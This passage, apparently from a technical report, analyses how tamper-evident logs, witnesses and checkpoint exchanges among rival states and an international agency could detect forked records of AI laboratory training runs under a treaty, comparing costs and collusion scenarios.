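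They conclude that only the clients of a dishonest service suffer. This is reasonable for time-stamping, where a client who paid B to stamp a document finds that C's clients will not accept the stamp. But in an agreement between rivals, B's clients are its own laboratories, which may be happy that C cannot see N. The loss falls on C, which entered the agreement to see such runs.

Their proposed repair has each service pass on the signed checkpoints it receives. Whenever A sends C its own checkpoint, A also sends every checkpoint it has received from others since it last wrote to C. C already has 3′ from B, so when it gets B's checkpoint 3 from A, the two together prove the fork. Maniatis and Baker compare this to a known solution of the Byzantine generals problem, in which generals must agree on a plan while some of them send different messages to different colleagues. Signatures help because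 A cannot invent a checkpoint in B's name. The paper leaves the repair to future work, so its measurements do not cover it.

Like a careful laboratory, B could avoid giving A and C checkpoints for the same step by sending A only odd steps and C only even ones. A should therefore pass on the proofs as well as the checkpoints. If the proofs skip no steps, the proof from step 3 to step 5 includes step 4, so C can calculate the running hash there and compare it with 4′. With shorter proofs or Merkle trees, fixed signing sizes are again the simpler remedy.

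Cross-anchoring therefore exposes a fork only if honest holders of both branches exchange what they hold. If A and C never do, B could maintain a separate branch for each of them for decades, even if both are honest and keep perfect logs.

With more than three states, B can split the others into two groups, one for each branch, and a single honest exchange between the groups will expose it. If A and C each deal only with B, the fork can last forever. Maniatis and Baker hoped to save work by having each service deal only with a few neighbours, but this would be risky among rivals. In a ring of ten states, two dishonest ones that were not neighbours could cut the honest ones into two groups that never heard from each other directly. If every state deals with every other, which takes 45 pairs for ten states, any two honest states exchange checkpoints directly, however many of the others are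 dishonest.

### What the exchanges cost

Once a second, Maniatis and Baker's prototype, Timeweave, handles its clients' requests, files the foreign checkpoints that have arrived, hashes its state and archive together, appends the result to its timeline, signs it and sends out receipts. Every ten minutes it also sends its own checkpoint to all the other machines. In their tests on a server with two 1 GHz Pentium III processors, the work grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of checkpoints arriving each second. With up to 1,000 machines, the upkeep took between 2 and 8% of the server's processing capacity. They concluded that several hundred services could exchange checkpoints efficiently every ten minutes, and that larger groups would have to do so less often.

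Three states would put almost no load on such a server. Each would receive two checkpoints every ten minutes, compared with about a thousand for a machine in the largest of those groups. If the states exchanged checkpoints every second, each would receive two a second, a rate that Maniatis and Baker thought even a low-end server could manage. Their proofs would also be shorter today, since the longest proof in a Timeweave timeline of a billion steps is about 20 kB, while a consistency proof in a Merkle tree log of that size needs about 1 kB.

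The repair needs more traffic because the number of copies grows with the cube of the number of services. If 1,000 services exchange checkpoints, they send about a million in each round, and passing on everything they received in the previous round adds about a billion copies. Three states send six checkpoints and pass on six. With a 2,420-byte ML-DSA-44 signature on each, the twelve come to about 30 kB, plus proofs. Ten states would send 90 and pass on 720, or about 2 MB. The repair that Maniatis and Baker left for later would therefore add little traffic for a treaty, though it would have added far more for the large groups they had in mind.

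Rival governments may not want to connect their logging systems, but a person can carry a checkpoint between them. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, by Schneier and Kelsey, describes one version of its protocol that uses couriers and diskettes and another that works over a voice line. The voice version shortens the hash to 20 decimal digits, and the paper warns that this gives no protection against somebody who can choose both of the colliding inputs. A state forking its own log can choose both, and would need only about ten billion attempts to find two branches with the same shortened hash. Officials who read a checkpoint over the telephone should therefore read all of it.

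### Who compares the branches

In Maniatis and Baker's repair, the custodians do the comparing, while Hof and Carle leave it to their monitor, which checks the entries in the receiving log against its own copy of the sender's log. Hof and Carle call this cross logging, and they kept the interface small so that unrelated organisations, such as other Linux distributions, could take part. The receiving log only has to accept one new kind of entry and does not check whether each checkpoint extends the previous one.

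Each checkpoint carries the sender's signature, so the receiving log cannot frame the sender with an invented one. The receiving log must also sign a promise to enter each checkpoint, and the sender keeps these promises as proof of submission if the receiving log omits one. But if the two logs collude, the receiving log can fork too and record a different branch of the sender's log in each version. The monitor would read one version and the victim the other, and both would find matching entries.

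Hof and Carle say that one honest log is enough to detect a fork. This depends on a check missing from the previous example, where B's fork goes unnoticed even though A's and C's logs are both honest. In Hof and Carle's system, a reader who receives a checkpoint from the sender also checks that it appears in the other operator's log. If C insisted on finding 3′ in A's log before relying on it, B would have to submit 3′ to A, which already holds 3 and would see that 3′ does not continue it. C remains exposed as long as it looks only in its own log, so each state should check its rivals' logs as well as its own.

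The measurements in their paper come from replaying 3,010 Debian releases and cover a single log server, not the performance of cross logging between operators. Still, adding one small entry per checkpoint should not be difficult.

Readers can also compare checkpoints themselves. *CONIKS* (Melara, Blankstein and colleagues, 2015) describes directories of encryption keys for messaging services, where a service might give one user a false key and another user the true one. About once an hour, each service signs a new root that includes a hash of the previous root, and sends it to the other services. They audit it by checking the signature and the link to the previous root, and keep the latest one. A user's software then compares the root its own service shows it with the root that one or more other services, chosen at random, have received from that service.

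With hourly roots, auditing one service takes about 2.5 kB a day, and Melara and colleagues estimate that a single machine could audit thousands. Because users choose at random which services to ask, a dishonest service cannot predict the choice, and a longer list of services makes it harder to guess. Three states cannot rely on this unpredictability, because if C wants a second opinion on B's checkpoint, it can only ask A, and B knows it. C should therefore ask A every time.

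In Melara and colleagues' system, a service stores the other services' roots next to its own directory but does not include them in the roots it signs. A dishonest service can therefore tell one user that it has seen 3 and another that it has seen 3′ without contradicting anything it has signed. If the logs were cross-anchored, A would have to fork its own log to give two answers about B's.

The CONIKS project's website says that the system detects attacks only after they happen, and that the opportunity for an attack depends on how often the services publish signed roots. It also says that a signed promise to include an entry does not prevent a fork. Maniatis and Baker's receipts do not prevent one either, because a receipt from B shows only that A's checkpoint is in the branch B presents to A, and there may be another branch.

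### Two rivals alone

If A and B have an agreement only with each other, B's log has one foreign reader, the government of A. B could still show an inspector at one of its sites a different branch from the one it sends to A's capital, but A can compare the two copies once the inspector returns home. Each state has to trust only its own officials and equipment, so the honesty condition is easy to meet.

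A's copy of B's checkpoints protects A against B rewriting its history, while the copy of A's checkpoints in B's log mainly protects A's reputation. If B accuses A of having written a year's records last week to cover up a violation, A can produce B's receipts, which show that B's log has covered the hashes of those records all along. B can deny this only by disowning its own checkpoints.

The receipts would also help a tribunal or neutral state that trusted neither side. The tribunal would not have to decide whose archive to believe, because each checkpoint has its owner's signature. If A produces a checkpoint signed by B that is inconsistent with the log B has shown the tribunal, either B has forked its log or it will have to claim that somebody stole its key. But B may have kept a separate branch for the tribunal, so the tribunal cannot rely on B's submission alone and has to ask A for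 its copies.

Rivalry gives the two logs some independence, which Hof and Carle could not get from two logs both managed by Debian. But A and B could still have a common interest, and might each tolerate the other's secret run and hide both from everyone else. The checkpoints in each log would then match the other's false history, and no arrangement between these two logs alone would reveal the deception.

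### Adding a third state

When C joins, a fork becomes useful to B again, because A and C may know different things about B's laboratories. The outcome depends on how A and C behave.

| A and C | What happens to B's fork |
|---|---|
| Both are honest and pass on B's checkpoints | It comes to light at their next exchange |
| Both are honest but send each other only their own checkpoints | It stays hidden unless somebody reads both logs |
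| A is honest and C is helping B | A holds only one branch, and C conceals the other |

In the last case B hardly needs a fork, because it can give A a single false history and C can confirm it. A's copies still prevent B from changing that history later, but comparing checkpoints will not show that it is false. In general, B needs a fork only when it must deceive two honest parties in different ways, and those parties can defeat the fork by exchanging checkpoints.

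A and C may also be rivals who don't want to help each other. Suppose C sends A checkpoint 3′, and A notices that it conflicts with A's copy of checkpoint 3. A now knows that B has forked its log, but may prefer to use this in private negotiations with B without telling C. The states should therefore pass on every checkpoint automatically, before anyone knows whether it reveals a conflict. Anchoring helps to enforce this. A has entered checkpoint 3 in its own log and given B a receipt for it, so if C may read all the foreign checkpoints in A's log, A can hide 3 from C only by forking its own log too.

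Exchanging national checkpoints does not expose forks in laboratory logs. As with a root log, B can enter both versions of a forked laboratory log in one unforked national log, so A and C also have to check the laboratory checkpoints themselves.

### A rival that refuses or denies

A state may refuse to take part in an exchange, or deny afterwards that it happened. Schneier and Kelsey's hash lattice, which is older than Maniatis and Baker's scheme, handles failed exchanges. They designed it for machines such as electronic wallets, which pay one another and only occasionally contact a bank. The first wallet logs that it is about to send a message, with the recipient and the time, and then sends its current hash. The second checks that the time is about right, logs the hash and replies with its own, which the first logs. If the second disagrees about the time, it logs both times and returns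 an error code. If the first gets an error, or no answer before a deadline, it logs that too, so every attempt leaves two entries in the sender's log.

States could adopt this practice, but it would give them weaker evidence. The hash a wallet sends has no signature of its own, and the receiver does not check that it continues the previous one. That is acceptable when there is a bank that everyone trusts and that eventually collects every wallet's logs, but states A and B have no such party. If A logs that B never answered, A has only its own word for it, and B can reply that nothing arrived. No protocol between the two of them can give A a proof of receipt that B refuses to sign.

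B has good reason to accept A's checkpoints, because they stop A from rewriting its records. B may want to avoid giving receipts or sending its own checkpoints, though. If B refuses to give receipts, A can send its checkpoints to C and have C deliver them to B. C's receipt proves that the checkpoint existed by a certain time. It does not prove that B received the checkpoint, but to deny receiving it, B would have to contradict two governments whose log entries match.

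If B sends A no checkpoints, A has nothing to hold B to, which is worse. Melara and colleagues expected that powerful services might withhold their signed roots from services they did not collude with. Users who have seen the roots can then give them to an honest service, which checks the signatures and distributes the roots further. Among the three states, C would pass B's checkpoints to A, as the repair for forks already requires. A can accept these checkpoints from anyone because B has signed them. B could then keep its checkpoints from A only by withholding them from C as well, which everyone would notice.

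B might also stop sending checkpoints to everyone for a while and blame a technical fault. In Melara and colleagues' design, each signed root includes the time the next one is due, and the user's software decides whether to accept a late one. An agreement should instead set how late a checkpoint may be. A long silence also weakens B's own evidence. If B sends nothing for a month and then sends one checkpoint covering all of it, A can tell only that each new record was added sometime that month, so B can no longer prove that it registered a run on time.

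Once B has given A a receipt, it cannot easily deny having received A's checkpoint. B could show C a branch of its log that omits A's checkpoint, but A's receipt leads to a checkpoint signed by B, and C will find that this checkpoint conflicts with its own copy. If B denied receiving A's checkpoint, it would give A and C proof that it had forked its log.

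## Catching a fork made by the root log itself

The root log has no log above it to commit its custodian to a single version. If the agency and state A collude, B and C can each receive a different, complete set of logs that passes every check. To detect the fork, someone outside the path has to compare the root checkpoints that B and C received.

Fasllija's *Split-View Attack Protection for Transparency Systems* calls witnessing proactive, because outsiders check a checkpoint before readers accept it, and gossip reactive, because readers compare checkpoints they have already accepted. For a treaty, the choice between them affects whether an inspector learns of a fork before or after certifying that a state kept the agreement.

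### Witnesses who never talk to each other

In an earlier scheme, a large group of witnesses cooperated to produce one joint signature. *Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) removes this cooperation by having each witness sign alone. The reader gathers the signatures and decides whether there are enough. With the agency as the log's custodian, the protocol works as follows.

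1. The agency sends its new checkpoint to every witness.
2. Each witness that is online makes the usual consistency check against the newest checkpoint it has stored, and stores the new one if it passes. If it fails, the witness can hand both checkpoints and the failed proof to an auditor.
3. A reader asks all the witnesses for their latest few checkpoints, and each witness signs the ones it returns.
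4. The reader accepts a checkpoint only if enough witnesses returned the same one.

The reader asks for several checkpoints because a witness that was offline may have missed the newest one. The protocol prevents a fork even if the custodian and a limited number of witnesses misbehave in any way they choose, because one of the two versions never collects enough signatures for a reader to accept it.

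Meiklejohn and colleagues ran simulations on a single workstation, with a delay of 100 milliseconds on every message. In a setting modelled on Certificate Transparency, with 25 witnesses that were online 99% of the time, a new checkpoint reached enough witnesses in about half a second. A reader then needed about 0.2 seconds and 17 to 44 kB to collect the signatures, depending on how many checkpoints it requested. In a harsher setting, with a quarter of the witnesses dishonest and the rest online only 90% of the time, the log had to repeat its requests and took 3.1 seconds. Nearly all of this time is network delay, since a witness's own work (checking one signature, checking one proof and signing) takes under 0.3 milliseconds.

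An agreement with three witnesses would need far less data. A reader who asks each witness for one checkpoint receives 528 bytes in total with the short signatures used in the simulation, or about 15 kB with ML-DSA-44.

### Counting witnesses and signatures

Let there be n witnesses, of whom f are dishonest, and let readers require k signatures. The agency wants B to accept checkpoint R and C to accept R′, where neither continues the other. It needs k signatures on each, or 2k in all. An honest witness supplies at most one of them, because whichever checkpoint arrives second fails its consistency check. A dishonest witness can sign both. The most the agency can collect is therefore

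```
(n − f)  +  2f   =   n + f
```

and a fork is impossible if 2k > n + f. If 2k is no larger than n + f, the agency can succeed by having the dishonest witnesses sign both versions and dividing the honest ones between them. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove the same threshold in the form 2k = n + f + 1.

In a small agreement, the three witnesses might be A, B and the agency. If readers require two signatures, the condition is 4 > 3 + f, which holds only when no witness is dishonest. A dishonest agency can sign both R and R′, then get A's signature on R and B's on R′, so that each reader counts two valid signatures. Because the agency is also the custodian of the root log, this rule can't stop the fork that the witnesses are there to prevent. It would help only against a thief who stole the root log's key but not the agency's separate witness key.

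If readers require all three signatures, the condition becomes 6 > 3 + f, and the log can tolerate two dishonest witnesses. One honest witness is enough because every version needs its signature, and it won't sign two that conflict. But any of the three can also block updates to readers by not signing. The agency can keep adding entries, but readers stay on the last checkpoint that all three signed. State A could stop signing the day before an embarrassing record was due to reach the root log, or State B could stop during a trade dispute.

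To tolerate f witnesses who may either sign both versions or refuse to sign, an agreement must set k to at most n − f. Together with 2k > n + f, this gives n > 3f, so tolerating one bad witness takes four witnesses and three signatures. Fasllija reports that Parakeet, a design for directories of encryption keys, uses this ratio of 3f + 1 witnesses to 2f + 1 signatures.

Honest witnesses can also go offline, for example during a power cut. According to Meiklejohn and colleagues, readers keep receiving new checkpoints if each witness is online at least (k + f)/n of the time, where n is the number of witnesses, k is the number of signatures required and f is the number of dishonest witnesses. With four witnesses, three required signatures and one dishonest witness, that threshold is 100%. With six witnesses, four required signatures and one dishonest witness, the threshold is 83%.

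| Witnesses | Signatures required | Dishonest witnesses tolerated | Missing signatures tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

The top row shows that the agency adds nothing as a witness of its own log. If only A and B witness it and both must sign, one of them can be dishonest along with the agency, just as when all three must sign.

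Two or three rivals should probably require every witness's signature. A missing signature would then halt the log, which everyone would notice at once, whereas a fork might go unnoticed for years. Sigsum makes the same choice in its first design document, so an attacker who controls the log but not enough of its witnesses can at most deny service. The agreement would have to say how long a signature may be missing, and it should require any witness that refuses to sign to produce the conflicting checkpoints or failed proof that justifies the refusal.

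### National logs as witnesses of the root

Meiklejohn and colleagues say that other log servers could act as witnesses without loss of security. Certificate Transparency logs must belong to independent organisations and are named in a published list that seldom changes, so readers would all know the same witnesses. A treaty could use its national aggregators as witnesses in the same way. Each national body already has signing keys, staff and a connection to the agency, and a treaty annex could list the keys.

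The remark depends on the logs being independent, which is harder to assume here. The agency has little to gain from forking the root log, but a state that wants to present two different histories would gain, and that state would be one of the witnesses. An agreement whose only witnesses are A, B and C should therefore plan for at least one dishonest witness. Requiring two signatures out of three is not enough, because A can sign both versions while B signs one and C the other.

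Rivalry helps if the agreement requires all three signatures. B then needs to trust only its own witness to know that no reader accepts a root checkpoint that conflicts with the ones B has signed.

A national body can also enter each root checkpoint in its own aggregator. Like cross-anchoring between states, this makes it harder for the root log's operator to hide having signed both R and R′. Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues note in *Aggregation-Based Certificate Transparency Gossip* (2018) that relying on other logs in this way avoids building a separate set of witnesses, but makes the witnesses fewer and less diverse.

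Neutral witnesses would enlarge it again. A witness sees only the log's size, a time, a root hash and a proof made of hashes, so a neutral government or a university could take part without seeing anyone's records. Meiklejohn and colleagues kept the demands on witnesses low to make recruiting easier. But the formula counts independent parties, and a government that runs two witnesses counts as two dishonest ones if it cheats. With six witnesses and four required signatures, the agreement can tolerate one dishonest witness. If A secretly controls two of the six, 2k and n + f are both 8, and the fork succeeds.

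### Readers who count different witnesses

The formula assumes that all readers choose their signatures from the same list. Meiklejohn and colleagues prove that a fork is impossible only between a reader and a mirror (a reader who keeps a full copy of the entries) that use the same witnesses. It follows that two readers who share those witnesses with the mirror cannot see different logs either.

In a 2022 exchange on Sigsum's mailing list, a participant named Niels pointed out that if a reader and a monitor trust entirely separate sets of witnesses, the log can show each set a different tree without anyone noticing. This can happen even if every witness is honest. The monitor then searches one version of the log for forbidden training runs, while the reader, here an inspector, accepts proofs from the other.

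Two readers whose witness lists only partly overlap may still be shown different logs. Suppose one reader requires k₁ signatures and the other k₂, and their lists name u different witnesses between them. By the same counting as before, they can be sure of seeing the same log only if k₁ + k₂ > u + f. Say that B's inspectors require three signatures from A, B, C and a neutral state, while C's inspectors require three from A, C and two other neutral states. The lists share A and C but name six witnesses between them, and 3 + 3 is not more than 6, so the condition fails even if f = 0. The agency can get A, B and the first neutral state to sign one version, and C and the other two neutral states to sign another.

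Readers may have good reasons to trust different witnesses. Meiklejohn and colleagues let each reader set its own policy, and mention that Google's browser might insist on a witness run by Google. Sigsum's design document lists the choice of trustworthy witnesses among its unsolved problems. An agreement can settle this by fixing a minimum rule for all readers. A state may then demand further signatures, since a stricter policy cannot allow a fork that the minimum rule excludes.

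Replacing a witness temporarily creates the same difficulty, which Meiklejohn and colleagues leave to future research. Suppose an agreement requires three signatures out of four and one neutral state replaces another. Until everyone has the new list, the old and new lists together name five witnesses. The condition is then 6 > 5 + f, so the agreement can no longer tolerate the one dishonest witness it was designed for. One remedy would be to enter the new list in the root log, require enough signatures from each list on the checkpoint that covers it, and have the departing witness sign nothing afterwards.

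Niels also proposed that a witness stay anonymous until it returns its signature. If a log's operator can tell which witness is asking before the log commits to a checkpoint, the operator can give each witness a different version. Sigsum's witnesses at least start the exchange themselves, by polling each log every minute or more often. Three governments with known network addresses would find it hard to stay anonymous, though they could fetch the checkpoint through a relay or from a public page that the agency updates at a fixed hour.

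### Routers that copy checkpoints

Dahlberg and colleagues wanted to protect readers who do nothing themselves. In their design, routers and switches copy any passing packet that contains a checkpoint and forward the original unchanged. A separate program collects the copies and later, perhaps once a day, requests consistency proofs from the log over a path that the log's operator cannot link to that router, such as the anonymity network Tor. The operator cannot tell which version the router received, so it cannot maintain two versions for long without giving a wrong answer.

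This method detects a fork after it happens but does not prevent it. In the threat model, the attacker controls the log but not the whole route to the reader. If the attacker controls the whole route, the reader gets no protection. The attacker must also be unable to tell which routers make copies, or it would fork the log only for readers whose routes include no such routers.

Dahlberg and colleagues tested two devices to see whether an observer could tell that a router was copying checkpoints. A programmable network card forwarded traffic made up entirely of checkpoints at 10 gigabits a second, with or without copying. A Linux machine using one processor core slowed down as the share of checkpoints grew, and needed five cores to keep up at 10 gigabits a second. The researchers also traced routes for 20 days from about 3,500 networks, which represent 40% of IPv4 internet addresses. If the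 32 largest networks took part, they would cover 31.6% of these clients on the way to a Google server and 58.1% on the way to one run by NORDUnet, a Nordic research network. Google's machines are closer to most readers, so fewer routers lie in between. Routes hardly changed during the test, so readers who were not covered would probably stay uncovered.

An inspector from state B who works at a site in state A uses A's networks, so they are the isolated reader the design cannot help. Checkpoints also have to travel unencrypted, which Dahlberg and colleagues admit goes against the move towards encrypting everything.

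The anonymous request is easier to adopt. Fasllija describes a version that needs no special routers. A reader fetches the checkpoint once under its own name and once anonymously, then compares the two. B's government could do this every day with almost no effort. The method works only if many others also fetch the root checkpoint. If only three governments may read the root log, an anonymous request must come from one of them, and the agency can guess which. This is a reason to publish the root log, which contains only signed summaries of the national logs.

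### Comparing through the log's own channels

If two readers can send messages only through the custodian, they can sign them so that the custodian cannot alter them. But each reader needs the other's genuine key, and in a messaging service the custodian hands out the keys. *Fortress* (Kucherenko, Chase and Ghosh, 2026) presents a protocol meant to solve this problem. It relies on the contacts that users of a service already have, and needs no witnesses or public bulletin board.

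In each fixed period, called an epoch, the server sends every user an item on which all users should agree, such as a log's checkpoint. It also sends a signed digest of everybody's keys, and proofs that the digest includes the keys of the user's contacts and of their contacts. Each user signs the digest and the item, and the server forwards the signed copies to those same people. A user who receives a different digest for the same epoch holds two contradictory statements signed by the server, which anyone can verify.

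The difficult case is a user who loses a phone and needs a new key, because the server could distribute a false one. The server may also have stolen a contact's key, so direct contacts accept the new key only when a majority of the user's contacts have signed a digest that contains it. The user also has to meet or telephone one contact, because the server does not control those channels. Kucherenko and colleagues argue that every protocol needs this step, because a server that carries all of someone's messages can replace the new key and cut that person off unnoticed. Users make further calls if an expected message is missing, a signature fails, or too many contacts seem to have changed keys at once.

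Kucherenko and colleagues prove that, within four epochs, either all Fortress users hold the same item or at least one honest user holds proof that the server cheated. Users cannot fabricate such a proof against an honest server. Fortress, too, detects forks but does not prevent them. However, users wait several epochs before they treat an item as final, and by then the proof exists. For a root log signed once a day, four epochs are four days.

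The overhead figures for Fortress are estimates, not measurements. For a messaging service with 300 contacts per user and one-minute epochs, Kucherenko and colleagues expect about one call for each lost or replaced key. They call their result a first feasibility theorem. It assumes that everyone is online in every epoch and that the network of contacts never changes. It also assumes that the server steals the key of at most one user in each neighbourhood, and that this user's device keeps following the protocol.

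States would make this last assumption false, because a government that helps the agency would lie. If B and C are direct contacts, they will still find the fork whatever A does, as they would by passing on each other's checkpoints. If they are connected only through A, the proof no longer covers them. States would need less of the protocol, though, since much of it deals with people who lose their phones, and governments can exchange keys through their embassies and replace them rarely. With three states, the majority rule would be of little use because only one other state could vouch for a new key, so a courier would have to confirm each replacement.

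Fortress could work for a treaty whose members cannot agree on neutral witnesses. The states can check the agency using messages that the agency itself carries, and they need a separate channel only for new keys and missing messages.

### What a witness of the root does not learn

When the root log has 65,536 entries, a consistency proof contains at most 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. A witness receives just this proof and the checkpoint, which are enough to show that the agency has only added to its log. Because the witness never reads an entry, it cannot tell whether each national checkpoint continues the one before it, or whether A has entered two versions of laboratory A1's log side by side in one aggregator. Having six witnesses sign a root checkpoint instead of one therefore provides no more evidence about A1's records.

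Witnesses also do not learn what the agency has left out. If the agency ignores A's checkpoint for a week, the root log still grows properly and every proof holds. In Parakeet, as Fasllija describes it, a user whose update the service ignores can take it to the witnesses, who refuse to sign anything further until the service includes it. A national body could do the same with an ignored checkpoint.

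A witness could also read the entries before signing. Three national checkpoints a day take up about 7.5 kB with ML-DSA-44 signatures, plus a consistency proof for each. The witness could refuse to sign any root checkpoint that covers inconsistent checkpoints from a national log. This would stop a forked aggregator but not a forked laboratory log, which the witness could detect only with every laboratory checkpoint as well. A's government may be willing to show those to the agency and perhaps to B, but is unlikely to show them to a university that volunteered as a neutral witness. The neutral witnesses would then vouch only for the growth of the root log, and the states with a stake in the laboratory logs would have to read the entries themselves.

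## Four architectures under the same attacks

States A, B and C could link their logs in four ways: the three-level hierarchy, cross-anchoring between national logs, direct watching, or a mixed design. With direct watching, each laboratory sends its checkpoints straight to the other states, and there are no national or international logs. The mixed design adds a root log to cross-anchoring, so each state sends its national checkpoint to both the other states and the agency.

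The comparison uses one timetable, in which laboratories sign every ten minutes and the aggregators and the root log sign every hour. States that exchange checkpoints include everything they have received with their own next checkpoint. A is always the state that cheats, and the agency is honest except where noted in the table. Under the rules from the earlier sections, readers insist on the whole path and laboratories sign at fixed sizes. The table gives the longest time from when a laboratory enters a disputed record until an honest party holds evidence of the fork, ignoring network delays.

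| Attack | Direct watching | Hierarchy | Cross-anchoring | Mixed design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A1 forks its log alone | B and C, if they exchange A1's checkpoints: 20 min | A's national body, if it checks each submission: 10 min | A's national body, if it checks each submission: 10 min | A's national body, if it checks each submission: 10 min |
| A forks its laboratories' logs and its aggregator | B and C, if they exchange the laboratories' checkpoints: 20 min | Agency, if it also checks laboratory checkpoints: 1 h 10 min | B and C, if they pass on A's checkpoints and read the laboratories': 2 h 10 min | Agency, as in the hierarchy: 1 h 10 min. Failing that, B and C: 2 h 10 min |
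| Agency colludes with A | There is no agency | Nobody | There is no agency | B and C, as in cross-anchoring: 2 h 10 min |
| A and B collude against C | Nobody | Agency, if it also checks laboratory checkpoints: 1 h 10 min | Nobody | Agency, as in the hierarchy: 1 h 10 min. C, by comparing A's checkpoint with the root log's: 2 h 10 min |
| A custodian stops publishing | Every watcher: 10 min | National body for a laboratory: 10 min. Agency for a state, everyone for the root: 1 h | National body for a laboratory: 10 min. Other states for a state: 1 h | National body for a laboratory: 10 min. Everyone for a state or the root: 1 h |

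### Whom C can still rely on

A's own national body can catch a fork in ten minutes, the shortest time of any, but B cannot rely on this because it cannot tell from outside whether A1 is acting alone or on its government's orders. B therefore has to plan for the worse case, in which only the agency and other states can catch the fork. With direct watching the two cases look the same, because A's government has no log. An honest government in A may then be the last to hear that one of the country's laboratories has forked its log, unless it watches those laboratories too.

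If A and B collude, they defeat cross-anchoring, because C is the only honest state left and nobody honest holds a second branch to compare with C's. Their collusion doesn't affect the hierarchy, where A's checkpoints never pass through B's log, so the agency catches the fork as before. Cross-anchoring's weakness to collusion is limited to small agreements. If ten states all exchange checkpoints, A needs eight accomplices to isolate C.

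A corrupt agency does the reverse. In the hierarchy, B and C each receive a complete set of logs that passes every check. In the mixed design, they also hold the national checkpoints that A sent them directly, and they can see the conflict when they compare these. Adding a root log to cross-anchored logs therefore gives a corrupt agency no new way to hide A's fork, as long as the states keep exchanging checkpoints directly.

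In every design, C needs one honest partner. With direct watching or cross-anchoring, that partner must be another state, and in the hierarchy it must be the agency. In the mixed design it can be either, so A must win over both B and the agency.

The hierarchy in the table has no witnesses. If B and C both had to sign every root checkpoint before any reader accepted it, a corrupt agency could not show them different root logs, and the hierarchy would resist forks as well as the mixed design does. But A's checkpoints would still reach C only if the agency entered them, and the whole hierarchy would stop working if the agency stopped operating.

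### Forty laboratories, ten minutes apart

Suppose the agreement has ten states with forty laboratories in total. Each laboratory signs 144 checkpoints a day, so someone who watches all forty directly receives 5,760 a day, while a witness of an hourly root log receives 24. The data figures below assume ML-DSA-44 signatures and a consistency proof with each checkpoint.

| What a party reads | Checkpoints a day | Data a day | Forks it can find |
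|---|---|---|---|
| Root checkpoints only | 24 | 70 kB | Root log |
| Root checkpoints and the national checkpoints in the root log | 264 | 0.8 MB | Root log, national aggregators |
| National checkpoints from nine other states, including those they pass on | 1,944 | 6 MB | National aggregators |
| All laboratory checkpoints | 5,760 | 20 MB | Laboratory logs |

The root hash covers all 5,760 laboratory checkpoints, but a witness of the root never reads them. To find a conflict between two checkpoints, somebody has to fetch both and compare them.

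Monitors of certificate logs have to read every new entry. Under the IETF specification, those that do not keep the whole log are to check that the new entries produce the matching hashes in the consistency proof. A monitor should treat entries that stay unavailable for a long time as misbehaviour by the log. In the hierarchy, the laboratory checkpoints are entries in the ten aggregators, so a monitor looking for forked laboratory logs fetches the same 5,760 checkpoints it would get from the laboratories directly.

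The hierarchy makes it easier to share the reading. Once all the states have the same root log, every reader can see both versions of A1's log, and one honest reader per laboratory is enough to detect the fork. If each laboratory had three foreign readers, each state would follow twelve laboratories and read 1,728 checkpoints a day, and a fork would go undetected only if all three readers were dishonest. Direct watchers could divide the work in the same way, but readers would then have to require all three watchers' signatures on each checkpoint, and any of the three could hold up a laboratory's records by not signing.

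Computers can easily handle this load. Google runs a trial witness whose log list is named for its scale, 10 requests a second and 4,000 logs. Forty laboratories together would send one request every 15 seconds, 1/150 of that rate.

Staff are harder to provide. If one check in a thousand fails for an innocent reason, such as a network fault, somebody has to investigate about six alarms a day, any of which might be real. Valsorda's mailing-list thread *Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2* (2026), about the closing of a certificate log, suggests what could happen. Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitor, objected that closing a log before browsers stop trusting it sets off meaningless alarms, which make the meaningful ones less useful. Another participant was still working through logs from 2025 and thought he would stop because he no longer had the resources to keep up. A government under similar strain might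 stop reading the laboratory checkpoints and leave that to the agency. The mixed design would then protect against forked laboratory logs no better than the hierarchy, although nothing in the logs would have changed.

### What checkpoints give away

The checkpoints in Meiklejohn and colleagues' prototype are 112 bytes long: 32 for the root hash, 64 for the signature, and 8 each for the log size and the signing time. A rival reading a checkpoint can learn about the laboratory only from the size and the time.

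A direct watcher receives both 144 times a day for every laboratory. If A1 logs each automated research job, B could plot the readings and see when a research campaign began, how fast it grew and when it stopped. States may consider this pattern more sensitive than the individual records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls a registry of chip activity "highly private" and recommends using it only in zero-knowledge ways, which let a party check a claim without learning the data behind it.

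A laboratory that signs only when it has something new to enter reveals even more, since each signature marks an event. A fixed timetable prevents this, and dummy entries can hide how many records were added. If A1 brought every ten-minute interval up to 7,000 entries, it would add about a million a day, and its checkpoints would look the same on a holiday as during its largest project. But if A1 has 9,000 real records in one interval, it must either let the log grow faster than usual, so that B can see something is happening, or hold 2,000 records back and leave them unprotected for another ten minutes. A higher ceiling takes only 32 bytes per dummy entry, so the laboratories should set it generously.

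Earlier sections recommended fixed sizes because they make forks easy to prove. Fixed sizes also hide a laboratory's activity, which matters because readers need the same checkpoints to find a forked log as to follow the laboratory's work. Without padding, however the logs were arranged, B could not look for forks without also being able to follow that work.

But dummy entries may open another leak. To stop a state from smuggling out the results of undeclared work, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose tapping every cable between a data centre and the outside world and hashing all the data that passes, so that an auditor can later demand the data behind any hash. They consider that later checks on hashed data cannot stop leaks through timing, and they assign timing to a separate gateway device. Checkpoints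 also leave the data centre, so the gateway would have to release them on schedule, regardless of when the laboratory produced them.

Dummy entries could leak far more data than the timing of entries could. An outsider cannot tell a 32-byte dummy from the hash of a real record, so a million dummies a day could carry 32 MB of encrypted results out of the laboratory. A laboratory can reduce this risk by sending out only checkpoints and proofs, keeping the entries on site, and letting inspectors open a random sample of them.

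The four designs share this information with different parties. With direct watching, every watcher receives the size of every laboratory's log. In the hierarchy, the agency and the state's own national body need these sizes, but a witness of the root does not. With ten states reporting hourly, the root log grows by ten entries an hour whatever the laboratories do. A national aggregator's size reveals slightly more. Four laboratories add 24 entries an hour, so a rival could notice when a fifth opened or one of the four missed a signing. With cross-anchoring and in the mixed design, each rival that looks for forked laboratory logs must receive the sizes of those logs.

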